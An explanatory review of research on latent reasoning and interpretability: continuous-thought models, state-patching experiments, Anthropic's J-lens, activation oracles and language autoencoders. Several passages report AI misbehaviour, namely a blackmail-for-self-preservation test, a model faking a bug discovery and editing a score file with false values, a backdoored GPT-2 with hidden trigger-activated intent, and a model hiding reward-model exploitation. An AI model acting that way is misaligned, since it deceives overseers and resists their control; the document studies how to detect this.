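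The edits to single thoughts had larger effects because the researchers chose edits that favoured an answer. Almost any input that influences a network can be changed in a direction that makes a given output more likely. Similarly, calculated changes to an image's pixels can change a classifier's label, even though no single pixel represents the label. The edits to thoughts show that thoughts can influence the answer, but not that one of them represents "5 × 8 = 40".

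Chang and colleagues also used their findings to adjust the thoughts during ordinary use. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in every setting they report. The largest gain corresponds to about 24 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous thoughts are mostly placeholders. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (December 2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Soft Thinking, fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or with five Coconut-style thoughts. They then swapped the written steps, or the thoughts, between exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

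| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Own written steps | Swapped written steps | Own thoughts | Swapped thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

Swapping written steps changed between 53% and 75% of the answers, while swapping latent thoughts changed between 8% and 23%. Zhang and colleagues also tried to give the models a happy persona by shifting their hidden states in a direction found by a probe. For Llama 3 8B, shifting the states of the written steps raised the share of answers that fitted the persona from 26% to 100%. Shifting the latent thoughts raised it only from 3% to 3.75%.

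But these models were trained to use thoughts on ProntoQA, where they don't need them, and then tested on exam questions and opinions. That training gave them little incentive to store anything about history or medicine in their thoughts. Written steps also often state the answer, so swapping them can give the model the answer to a different question. The results show that thoughts trained on one task may have little influence on others, which is a narrower conclusion than that they are placeholders.

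Zhang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions where option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. In another experiment, each training question came with a passage that hinted at the right answer. On test questions, the model was almost always right when the passage hinted at the right answer and almost always wrong when it hinted at a wrong one. These failures are serious, but the experiments didn't include a model trained on the same biased data without thoughts, which might have learned the same shortcuts.

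The best evidence that thoughts carry information the model uses comes from Aswal and colleagues, who had also shown how misleading decoded patterns can be. They ran a model on one problem and saved its hidden states. They then ran it on a second problem with a different answer, and replaced some of its states with the saved ones. They measured how far this restored the model's original predictions:

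recovery = 1 − KL<sub>patched</sub> / KL<sub>unpatched</sub>.

Each KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions, measured with or without the replacement. A recovery of 1 means the replacement fully restores the original predictions, and 0 means it has no effect.

On ProsQA, restoring the states at the question brought back the original predictions, while restoring the thoughts had no effect. On maths, restoring all the thoughts together worked best for both Coconut and CODI, even though the question still came from the second problem. Restoring a single thought had only a small effect.

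Aswal and colleagues then found the directions in each thought that most affected the model's loss. On maths, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. On ProsQA, removing them left accuracy intact, but greatly amplifying them changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. Thoughts can therefore influence an answer even when the model doesn't need them. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of thoughts is a matter of degree.

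### Why the experiments disagree

Several of these experiments in effect give a model the hidden states from another problem. This had a strong effect on maths in GPT-2, almost none on maths in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and little on exam questions.

The most likely explanation is that the models differed in how much they needed the thoughts. GPT-2 can solve few of the maths problems immediately. Llama 3 8B can solve many more, and Coconut helped it much less. A larger model may work out much of the answer while it processes the question. Replacing the thoughts doesn't remove that computation, because the position that produces the answer can attend to the question directly. The same explanation fits ProsQA, which even GPT-2 can solve without thoughts after suitable training.

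The measurements also differed. Chang and colleagues counted changed answers, while Aswal and colleagues measured changes in probabilities, which can shift a good deal before an answer changes. A direct test would be to swap an 8-billion-parameter model's thoughts only on problems it can't solve without them. If the explanation is right, the swaps should matter much more on those problems.

None of these experiments changed just one intermediate result, such as turning the 40 in Carmen's problem into 50. Aswal and colleagues restored whole sets of thoughts, and Chang and colleagues moved single thoughts towards an answer. Some earlier studies of CODI did patch individual states, but Aswal and colleagues consider that evidence largely observational and mostly limited to one task. We can reasonably say that thoughts collectively carry information that small models use in maths, but the evidence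 that each thought acts as a particular step is much weaker.

### What would make a thought valid?

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, propose a common standard for vectors that replace written reasoning. It has four parts:

- **Causality:** replacing the text with the vector leaves the model's predictions about what comes next unchanged.
- **Minimality:** the vector keeps what the output requires and discards the rest of the input.
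- **Separability:** outputs with different meanings have distinguishable vectors.
- **Stability:** different wordings of the same output have nearly the same vector, and the vector for a question reflects the range of answers the model might give.

They prove that, for a finite set of inputs and under strict versions of these conditions, the four together are equivalent to their formal definition of validity. Since nobody can measure the properties exactly, they use approximations. For causality, they calculate how much of the written reasoning's effect the vector **T** recovers:

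*R*(**T**) = 1 − KL(**T**) / KL(∅).

KL(**T**) measures how much the predictions change when **T** replaces the text, and KL(∅) measures how much they change when the text is removed without a replacement. The original text scores 1 and an empty replacement scores 0. The comparison also includes random vectors and thoughts from other questions, to help separate the effect of a thought's content from the effect of having any vector there.

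Three training-free methods, including Soft Thinking, failed all four parts in tests on five models and 23 reasoning tasks. They recovered little of the written reasoning, and what they did recover wasn't specific to the question. CODI passed every part except minimality on GSM8K, as did SIM-CoT, a related method that trains each thought to match the text of a step. CoLaR, which learns compressed chains of thought, passed only separability and stability. For all three trained methods, the models got low-scoring questions wrong more often.

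These results suggest that CODI's thoughts contain useful information about the particular question. The standard does not require that people can read a thought, so it could in principle accept unfamiliar representations. But its test of causality uses written reasoning as the reference. If a model found a better method that it could not write down, its later predictions would differ from those that followed the text, and the model would fail the test. The standard therefore works for judging compressed text, but it could reject reasoning that a model cannot write down, which would be the most interesting kind to find.

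### Right and wrong paths in a looped model

The looped model Huginn starts each run from random noise, so it can reach different answers to the same question. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) sampled 100 runs for each problem in SVAMP (school maths) and MBPP (Python programming).

Plots of the hidden states over 32 loops covered problems that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. Runs that reached the right answer tended to follow similar paths and end close together, while the wrong runs were more scattered. The states changed sharply in the first few loops and barely at all in the last few, and they settled sooner on the maths problems than on the programming ones.

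Du and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from these states whether the answer would be right. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct run above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the classifier scored nearly 1.0 on SVAMP and about 0.8 on MBPP. Its predictions improved over the first several loops and then levelled off.

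Some of the classifier's success may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, since the test includes runs from many problems. Ranking only runs of the same problem would rule that out. Even then, the classifier would show only whether a calculation is going well, not what it consists of. Du and colleagues found similar signals across the layers of ordinary language models, so the signals aren't specific to looping.

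There is less evidence that Huginn's loops contain recognisable steps. Lu and others, cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, converted Huginn's hidden states into words and found evidence against a structured chain of thought. The conversion also became less meaningful at greater depth. Huginn may not take such steps, or it may represent them in a way that this method can't detect.

### Looking for hidden intentions

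If thoughts can hold information that the answer doesn't reveal, a model might also reason about doing harm while behaving well. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) built a small model meant to do this. Ramjee used Coconut's staged training to train GPT-2 on 12,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o.

Ramjee added two artificial trigger words, an arming trigger and a release trigger. The arming trigger came with immoral reasoning but a moral action. The release trigger led to the immoral action only when the arming trigger was also present. The model learned this well, choosing the moral action 94.2% of the time with neither trigger, 91.7% with the arming trigger alone, 93.8% with the release trigger alone, and 12.4% with both.

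For each of the six thoughts, Ramjee trained a linear probe to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He then tested whether the probe could tell prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither, although the model behaved nearly the same on both. In this test, the probe's accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% on the first thought to 58.3% on the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model first planning something immoral and then suppressing the plan.

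A simpler explanation is that a probe could be detecting a leftover trace of the arming trigger, which is present in only one group in each comparison. That trace might well fade in later thoughts. Ramjee's design rules out detection of the release trigger but not of the arming trigger. One control would be to add a word the model has learned to ignore and see whether a probe detects it just as easily. A stronger test would be to move the thoughts from an armed run into a run with only the release trigger. If the model then chose the immoral action, the thoughts themselves would be carrying the intention.

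Ramjee also acknowledges that a deliberately implanted intention may differ from one that arises naturally.

### What this implies for models that find their own methods

Coconut and CODI have readable steps partly because they were trained using written solutions. Most of the problems also have only a few steps, whose results are ordinary numbers or categories. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that converting thoughts into words may not work for models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. The high recovery rates for Coconut and CODI are therefore little reason to expect such models to be readable.

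The models in these experiments could often reach the answer from the question alone, so the results don't show that more capable models will make little use of their thoughts. If a problem had too many dependent steps for a model's layers to complete in one pass, the model would need its thoughts to carry results forward, but a written solution would not necessarily guide what those thoughts contained.

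Some looped models already come closer to this situation. Huginn and Ouro learned from text without anyone specifying what each loop should do. Researchers have also trained one version of LOTUS, a model that loops over blank positions, with written solutions and another without them. Applying the same decoding search and interventions to both versions would show how much of the hidden states' readability comes from the written solutions. If the expected steps appeared only in the version trained with solutions, the other would be a good place to look for methods that people did not teach it.

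## How well can internal states be translated into words?

Ordinary language models also reason in hidden states, and nobody trains those states to match the steps of a written solution. Researchers have several tools for translating these states into words. The simplest tools list the words that a state most resembles, while the most ambitious use another model to describe the state in full sentences. These descriptions can express more than a list of words, but they can also include invented details.

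### Reading states with the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens is the simplest translation tool. It takes the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into token scores and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. This works well for layers near the end because each layer only adds an update to the hidden state, so these layers represent things in nearly the same way as the last one. For earlier layers, the lens often produces meaningless fragments.

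A refinement called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer to best predict the model's final output. It therefore predicts the answer well but is poor at showing how the model got there. For a question with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, it listed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers but never ranked "Mars" first.

This comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The team, from Anthropic, overlaps with the one that studied how Claude counts characters. It introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change in a hidden state would affect what the model goes on to write. A Jacobian is a matrix of such effects. Here it gives the change in each number of the last hidden state for a small change in each number of an earlier one.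 The lens uses the average

*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub>],

where *h*<sub>*ℓ*,*t*</sub> is the hidden state at layer *ℓ* and position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or any later one. The average E runs over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. To translate a state, the researchers compute

lens(*h<sub>ℓ</sub>*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J<sub>ℓ</sub> h<sub>ℓ</sub>*)),

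where norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its output, and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

Averaging the Jacobian over many contexts separates the meaning of a state from its use in one particular sentence. For example, to continue the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model needs a state that stands for a spider. Strengthening that state here would mainly make "8" more likely, so a Jacobian calculated from this prompt alone might translate it as "8". Elsewhere the same state might lead to "venom" or "silk". Averaging dilutes these context-specific effects and leaves a general one, which is that the model becomes more likely to write "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call a representation with such a general effect verbalizable.

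On the Mars question, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but in lower layers it found only fragments such as "vah". The researchers also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model needed. The J-lens found that concept most reliably on all six, though it was only slightly ahead of the logit lens on two. It was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which is acceptable for a tool meant to show the steps before the answer.

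In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the J-lens finds almost nothing that makes sense. It is unclear whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or whether they contain something that can, but the lens can't read it.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives each token *i* in the vocabulary a vector *v<sub>i</sub>* at every layer. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the hidden state, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce practically any state. A translation that uses thousands of words is therefore always available and tells us nothing. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few. They define the J-space as the set of vectors of the form

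Σ *a<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>*, with every *a<sub>i</sub>* ≥ 0 and at most *k* of them above zero.

Usually, *k* is set to 25 or less, because about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once. A hidden state's J-space part is the point in the J-space closest to that state. The remainder after subtracting that point is the part outside the J-space.

The J-space part accounts for less than 10% of the variation in hidden states at every layer examined. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, so the remaining variation shouldn't be taken as thought without language. A feature that marks a word as a plural noun, for example, is about language even though it isn't tied to any one word. Interventions also showed that the share of variation doesn't measure importance.

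### Swapping a silent step

J-lens vectors can change a hidden state as well as describe it. To replace "spider" with "ant", the researchers put the two words' vectors side by side in a matrix *V* and calculate how much of each the state contains, *c* = *V*<sup>+</sup>*h*, where *V*<sup>+</sup> is the pseudoinverse of *V*. They then exchange the two amounts:

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*),

where σ swaps the entries of *c*. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", for example, the swap takes away 2.8 units of "spider" and adds 2.8 of "ant". Everything else in the state stays as it was. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs.

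A swap can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" before the model had written that line, it ended the line with "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme to suit the new plan.

When the unspoken middle step in 50 two-hop questions was swapped for a random alternative, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer matching the alternative 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so 70% of the time. Swaps of the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the swap doesn't change the answer directly, as it could if the vector for a middle step such as "spider" contained a little of the answer "8".

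These results leave open whether the rest of the hidden state could serve the same function. To test this, the researchers built vectors for the same concepts without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that mention or imply each concept. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part separately. One test asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. The other test used two-hop questions.

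| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | New two-hop answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part of a concept vector not linked to words made up about 93% of the vector in the naming test and 85–90% in the two-hop test, but it had much less effect than the word-linked part. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from rebuilding the word-linked part. This is good evidence that silent reasoning of this kind passes through states tied to words, at least when the middle step has a one-word name.

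The steps between those states may be quite different, and a lens that lists the result of each step can miss the method completely. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only near the end. It didn't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21. Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on other models suggests that this could involve combining positions on circles, which the model would have no reason to put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), cites earlier work by the Anthropic team in which a model's own account of how it added had little to do with how it actually added.

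### Work that bypasses the words

Models can use information for some tasks without going through the form of it that is linked to words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

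The J-lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, although only some of them depended on it. So even a correct translation doesn't show that the model is using what the translation describes.

Character counts give an even clearer contrast. An earlier Claude model represented them along a twisting curve and used them to decide where to break lines. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with different instructions, and used a swap to change every count in the forties to one in the sixties.

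| Task | Numbers listed by the J-lens | Normal response | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | breaks the line in about the right place | unchanged |
| Give the length of a line | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

The results were similar across 11 passages, though the swap was slightly imprecise, since it should have given 66. The model apparently uses one representation of the count to control line breaks and produces a second, linked to words, when a question requires it. How easily a state can be put into words therefore depends on how it is represented as well as on its content, even when the content is as simple as "46 characters".

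### Removing the J-space

If silent reasoning depends on word-linked states, a model should do worse without them. To test this, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the hidden state at every position, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to write next, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop the model from giving its answer.

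| Little affected | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a text is positive | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
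| | Writing sonnets |

With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text then holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the altered model as able to recall simple facts but without its "higher-order cognitive functions". This is too neat, because performance also fell sharply on trivia questions, many of which need only recall. The tasks in the left column also mostly involve choosing between options or copying from a passage, while those in the right column require the model to find particular words for itself. Removing word-linked directions could directly interfere with finding those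 words. The researchers protected the most likely next tokens, but not a word that the model was preparing for later in the sentence. The swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they test for a specific, predicted new answer.

A training experiment also supports the link between what a model could say and what it does. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They didn't train its behaviour on the tasks. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions of 176 words about ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The original model's score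 stayed at 0.25 after the same removal. On a second honesty test, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

### Reading what a model doesn't write

The J-lens can sometimes reveal an assessment before it appears in the text. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail the executive. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

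To find out whether that suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The model still refused in most runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. Because the model had often written down its suspicion before the directions were removed, reading the text would often have revealed it too, but later than reading the internal states did.

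Other cases come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, after failing to find a bug in some code, the model decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

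The J-lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide this aim. It decoded "reward" or "bias" from the model's internal states at the start of replies, even to unrelated questions, while the logit lens decoded neither.

These cases show that the J-lens can find unspoken assessments, but they don't show how often it misses them. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic thinking goes through the J-space. They warn that a harmful habit might become as automatic as breaking a line of text, and the lens might then not show it.

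### What a list of words leaves out

The word "fake" meant different things in these audits. It seems to have referred to the whole situation in the blackmail test, and to something the model was about to make up in the search for a bug. In a third case, it appeared next to "injection" and "fraud" while Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results designed to influence it. The lens doesn't show who is faking what, so the researchers have to infer this from context. They accept that the model may combine its concepts in ways that a list of words can't capture.

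Even individual words can mislead, because the J-lens can list a word that the model hasn't read and isn't thinking about in particular. When a model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens also listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few animals, it contained nearly all of the 80 in the full set, including those the model hadn't reached. When the words were unrelated, it contained only about six of those already read at any point, and one or two in a single layer. Twenty-five active words may therefore represent only one or two ideas.

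The J-lens also has vectors only for single tokens. For a question whose middle step was photosynthesis, the best it could produce was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear. They then averaged the model's hidden states at the end of these passages and calculated

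*t<sub>w</sub>* = (Σ + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>(μ<sub>*w*</sub> − μ),

where μ<sub>*w*</sub> is the average for the word *w*, μ is the average over all the words and Σ is the covariance of the states. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The resulting vector points in the direction that best separates passages leading up to *w* from the others.

This lens found the word "photosynthesis". Swapping its Tchaikovsky vector with its Beethoven vector also changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the final answer instead of an intermediate step, and it can find only words on its list.

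The lens can't identify a concept that has no one-word name, and may list only loosely related tokens or nothing recognisable. The researchers found states whose top tokens made no sense to them, and they can't tell whether these states contain noise, concepts with no one-word name, or something they failed to recognise.

Internal representations of numbers may match words poorly. In one experiment, researchers swapped the vectors for countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country. The answer that fit the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not match the vectors for words like "seven". The second possibility would fit the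 circular representations of numbers that researchers have found in other models.

The high success rates on two-hop questions show that some hidden reasoning is word-like, but not that all of it is. The researchers chose questions whose middle step was a single known word, such as "spider". If a model also took silent steps through states that no word describes, these experiments would not have found them.

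Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words may be so prominent because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a partly visual workspace. The lens would need a vocabulary of something other than words to detect the visual part.

### Is there a single workspace?

The term "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role. They found that the next layer's neurons amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

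Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark, but they are hardly neutral, since it supports the usefulness of their own theory. They also discussed the work with the team during the research and proposed further tests. In one, the first word of a sequence determined the last; for example, "violin" always led to "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. In another test, the model read a passage that implied France and had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake, but barely changed its ability to name France when asked.

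They also list differences from the brain. For example, loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They were unsure at first whether content enters the J-space all at once, as their theory requires. Later experiments blended two country names in the model's input. In early layers, the state changed gradually as the blend shifted from one country to the other, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, it switched sharply.

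The other invited responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). There, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three increasingly strong claims:

- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form one connected stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
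- That stream has the structure that workspace theory describes, with specialised modules that all receive its contents.

They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Their main doubt is about the method. The J-lens selects directions that strongly influence what the model writes, so it is not surprising that these directions also influence many parts of the network, possibly through unrelated mechanisms. The experiments with separately built concept vectors partly address this doubt, because they show that the word-linked part of a concept has a much larger effect than the rest. But they don't show that all such parts belong to one system.

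Butlin and colleagues also expect any real workspace to differ from the J-space. A model might have one representation for "dog" but several tokens for it, including "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". It might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, which no single token does. The J-space would then only roughly approximate the workspace, and counting the J-space's active words would not give the workspace's capacity.

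Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. As part of the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Li and others that similarly used the logit lens to find the middle step of a two-hop question and change the answer. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and a public demonstration runs it on open models.

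### Asking a model for a description

Other methods translate a state into sentences, which can express how concepts relate. Patchscopes, one of the earlier methods, inserts a hidden state from one run of a model into a new prompt that asks for a description. The model then completes the prompt as if the state had arisen there. This requires no training, but a state copied from one place may not work properly in another.

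An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, such as which animal a state represents. Training requires questions with known answers, so good results on those questions don't guarantee good results on states that nobody knows how to label. An oracle may also name a likely animal when the state represents none, because the question implies that there is one.

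Gurnee and colleagues built a more constrained version for Haiku 4.5, called the oracle lens. One model proposes several short phrases for a hidden state. A second model, which the researchers trained beforehand and then froze, turns each phrase into a vector. The method then finds the weighted sum of these vectors that best matches the original state. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to propose phrases that produce a close match.

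The phrases can be much more informative than single words. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic". In the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing the AI system's deletion. When the researchers let the model continue from there, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago".

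The match is evidence that the phrase's vector helps to reconstruct the state, but not that the sentence about deletion is a thought in the model's own words. Another phrase about deletion, without the words "my own", might reconstruct the state almost as well. The oracle is itself a language model, so it can supply grammar, a point of view and other details that make a phrase sound natural.

### Why a good reconstruction can still be wrong

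Natural language autoencoders take the same idea further. One model, the verbalizer *V*, writes a description of a hidden state *h*. Another, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training brings the rebuilt state as close as possible to the original, which in its simplest form means minimising

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because the original state is reconstructed from the text alone, and the reconstruction should be worse if the text leaves out something important.

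Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that everything in the description is represented in the hidden state, because the objective does little to discourage false additions. Suppose the verbalizer describes the painkiller message as "a nurse is worried about an overdose", although nothing in the hidden state represents a nurse. The reconstructor can learn to ignore the nurse and rebuild the state just as well, in which case the objective doesn't penalize the invented detail.

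The detail could even improve the reconstruction, because the two models train together and can develop a private code. The verbalizer might mention a nurse whenever a state has some property that is hard to describe, and the reconstructor might learn to restore that property whenever it reads "nurse". The description would then carry real information but give a human reader a false belief. Andreas, Dragan and Klein's distinction between a message that produces the right action and one that produces the right belief applies here too. Gurnee and colleagues think this joint training adds to the risk of invented content.

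A description can also score high while omitting something important. In the naming test, the J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variation in a concept vector but produced nearly all of the effect on what the model said. A description that let the reconstructor perfectly rebuild everything except that part would still account for about 93% of the variation.

The oracle lens reconstructs internal states less well than a natural language autoencoder does. It accounts for only 31% of the variation on average, after the states are rescaled so that every direction counts equally. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may recover only what is in the workspace, while the autoencoder is trained to rebuild the whole state. They also suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer invented details, because its second model is frozen and can't adapt to the first, and because the reconstruction has to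 be a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors. If they are right, its descriptions are more reliable even though its reconstructions are worse.

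## How can thinking be studied when words may not capture it?

Lenses, oracles and language autoencoders produce words even for a hidden state that no short description fits. But researchers can learn a good deal about a state without putting its contents into words. They can measure which inputs lead to similar states, replace parts of one state with parts of another, or track how a state changes.

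### Comparing arrangements

Two networks' hidden states can't be compared number by number, because each network learns its own coordinates and one may use 768 numbers where the other uses 4,096. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. The researcher runs both networks on the same items, calculates the distance between each network's states for every pair of items, and checks how well the two lists of distances agree. For example, a language model given colour names and a vision model given colour patches might both place orange between red and yellow, and far from blue. The lists would then agree, and the researcher could find this without labelling anything in either network.

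Such a match could show that an arrangement isn't peculiar to networks trained on text. But the scores are easy to inflate. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the score for unrelated networks depends on their width. Researchers also tend to compare many layers and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 pairs, and the best will often look good by luck. The study corrected for both problems and re-examined the claim that networks of different kinds, including those trained on text and on images, converge on the same representation of the world. Most of the evidence for a shared overall layout disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

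Even a properly corrected match reveals little about how a network uses its states. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. They also deliberately broke each explanation to see which scores could detect the errors. Some scores based on interventions reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the broken ones, but none based on outputs or on the similarity of representations did.

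### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

An interchange intervention tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm and its intermediate variables, then checks whether swapping a value inside the algorithm has the same effect as swapping the corresponding value inside the network.

The standard method for adding 27 and 64 carries a 1 to the tens column, while adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. Replacing the 1 in the first sum with the 0 from the second changes the method's answer from 91 to 81. To test whether a network works the same way, a researcher runs it on both sums and identifies the part of its state thought to hold the carry. The researcher then copies that part from the second run into the first and checks whether the network also outputs 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that give the predicted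 answer.

A variable seldom has a set of neurons to itself, so researchers usually have to search for it. In distributed alignment search, they train an invertible map φ that converts the hidden state *h* into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the variable. They swap only those coordinates and convert back:

*h*′ = φ<sup>−1</sup>(chosen coordinates of φ(*h*<sub>source</sub>), other coordinates of φ(*h*<sub>base</sub>)).

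Here the base is the problem the network is solving, and the source is the problem that supplies the new value. Training adjusts φ, but not the network, until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. In most studies φ is just a rotation.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which a simple algorithm explains a network if intervening on each has corresponding effects. The algorithm's variables don't need names. A variable could be a position on a circle, or a weighted set of places in a graph. But the method can confirm an unfamiliar way of thinking only after a researcher has guessed the algorithm.

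### Can any network implement any algorithm?

The main objection is that the search may succeed too easily. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how complicated φ can be, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof also assumes, among other things, that different inputs always leave the network in different states, that every layer has, for each possible answer, a state that produces it, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

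This is roughly because every input produces a different hidden state. A complicated enough map can identify the input from that state, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce a new state that leads to that answer. The network then only has to turn the new state into an answer that the map has already computed.

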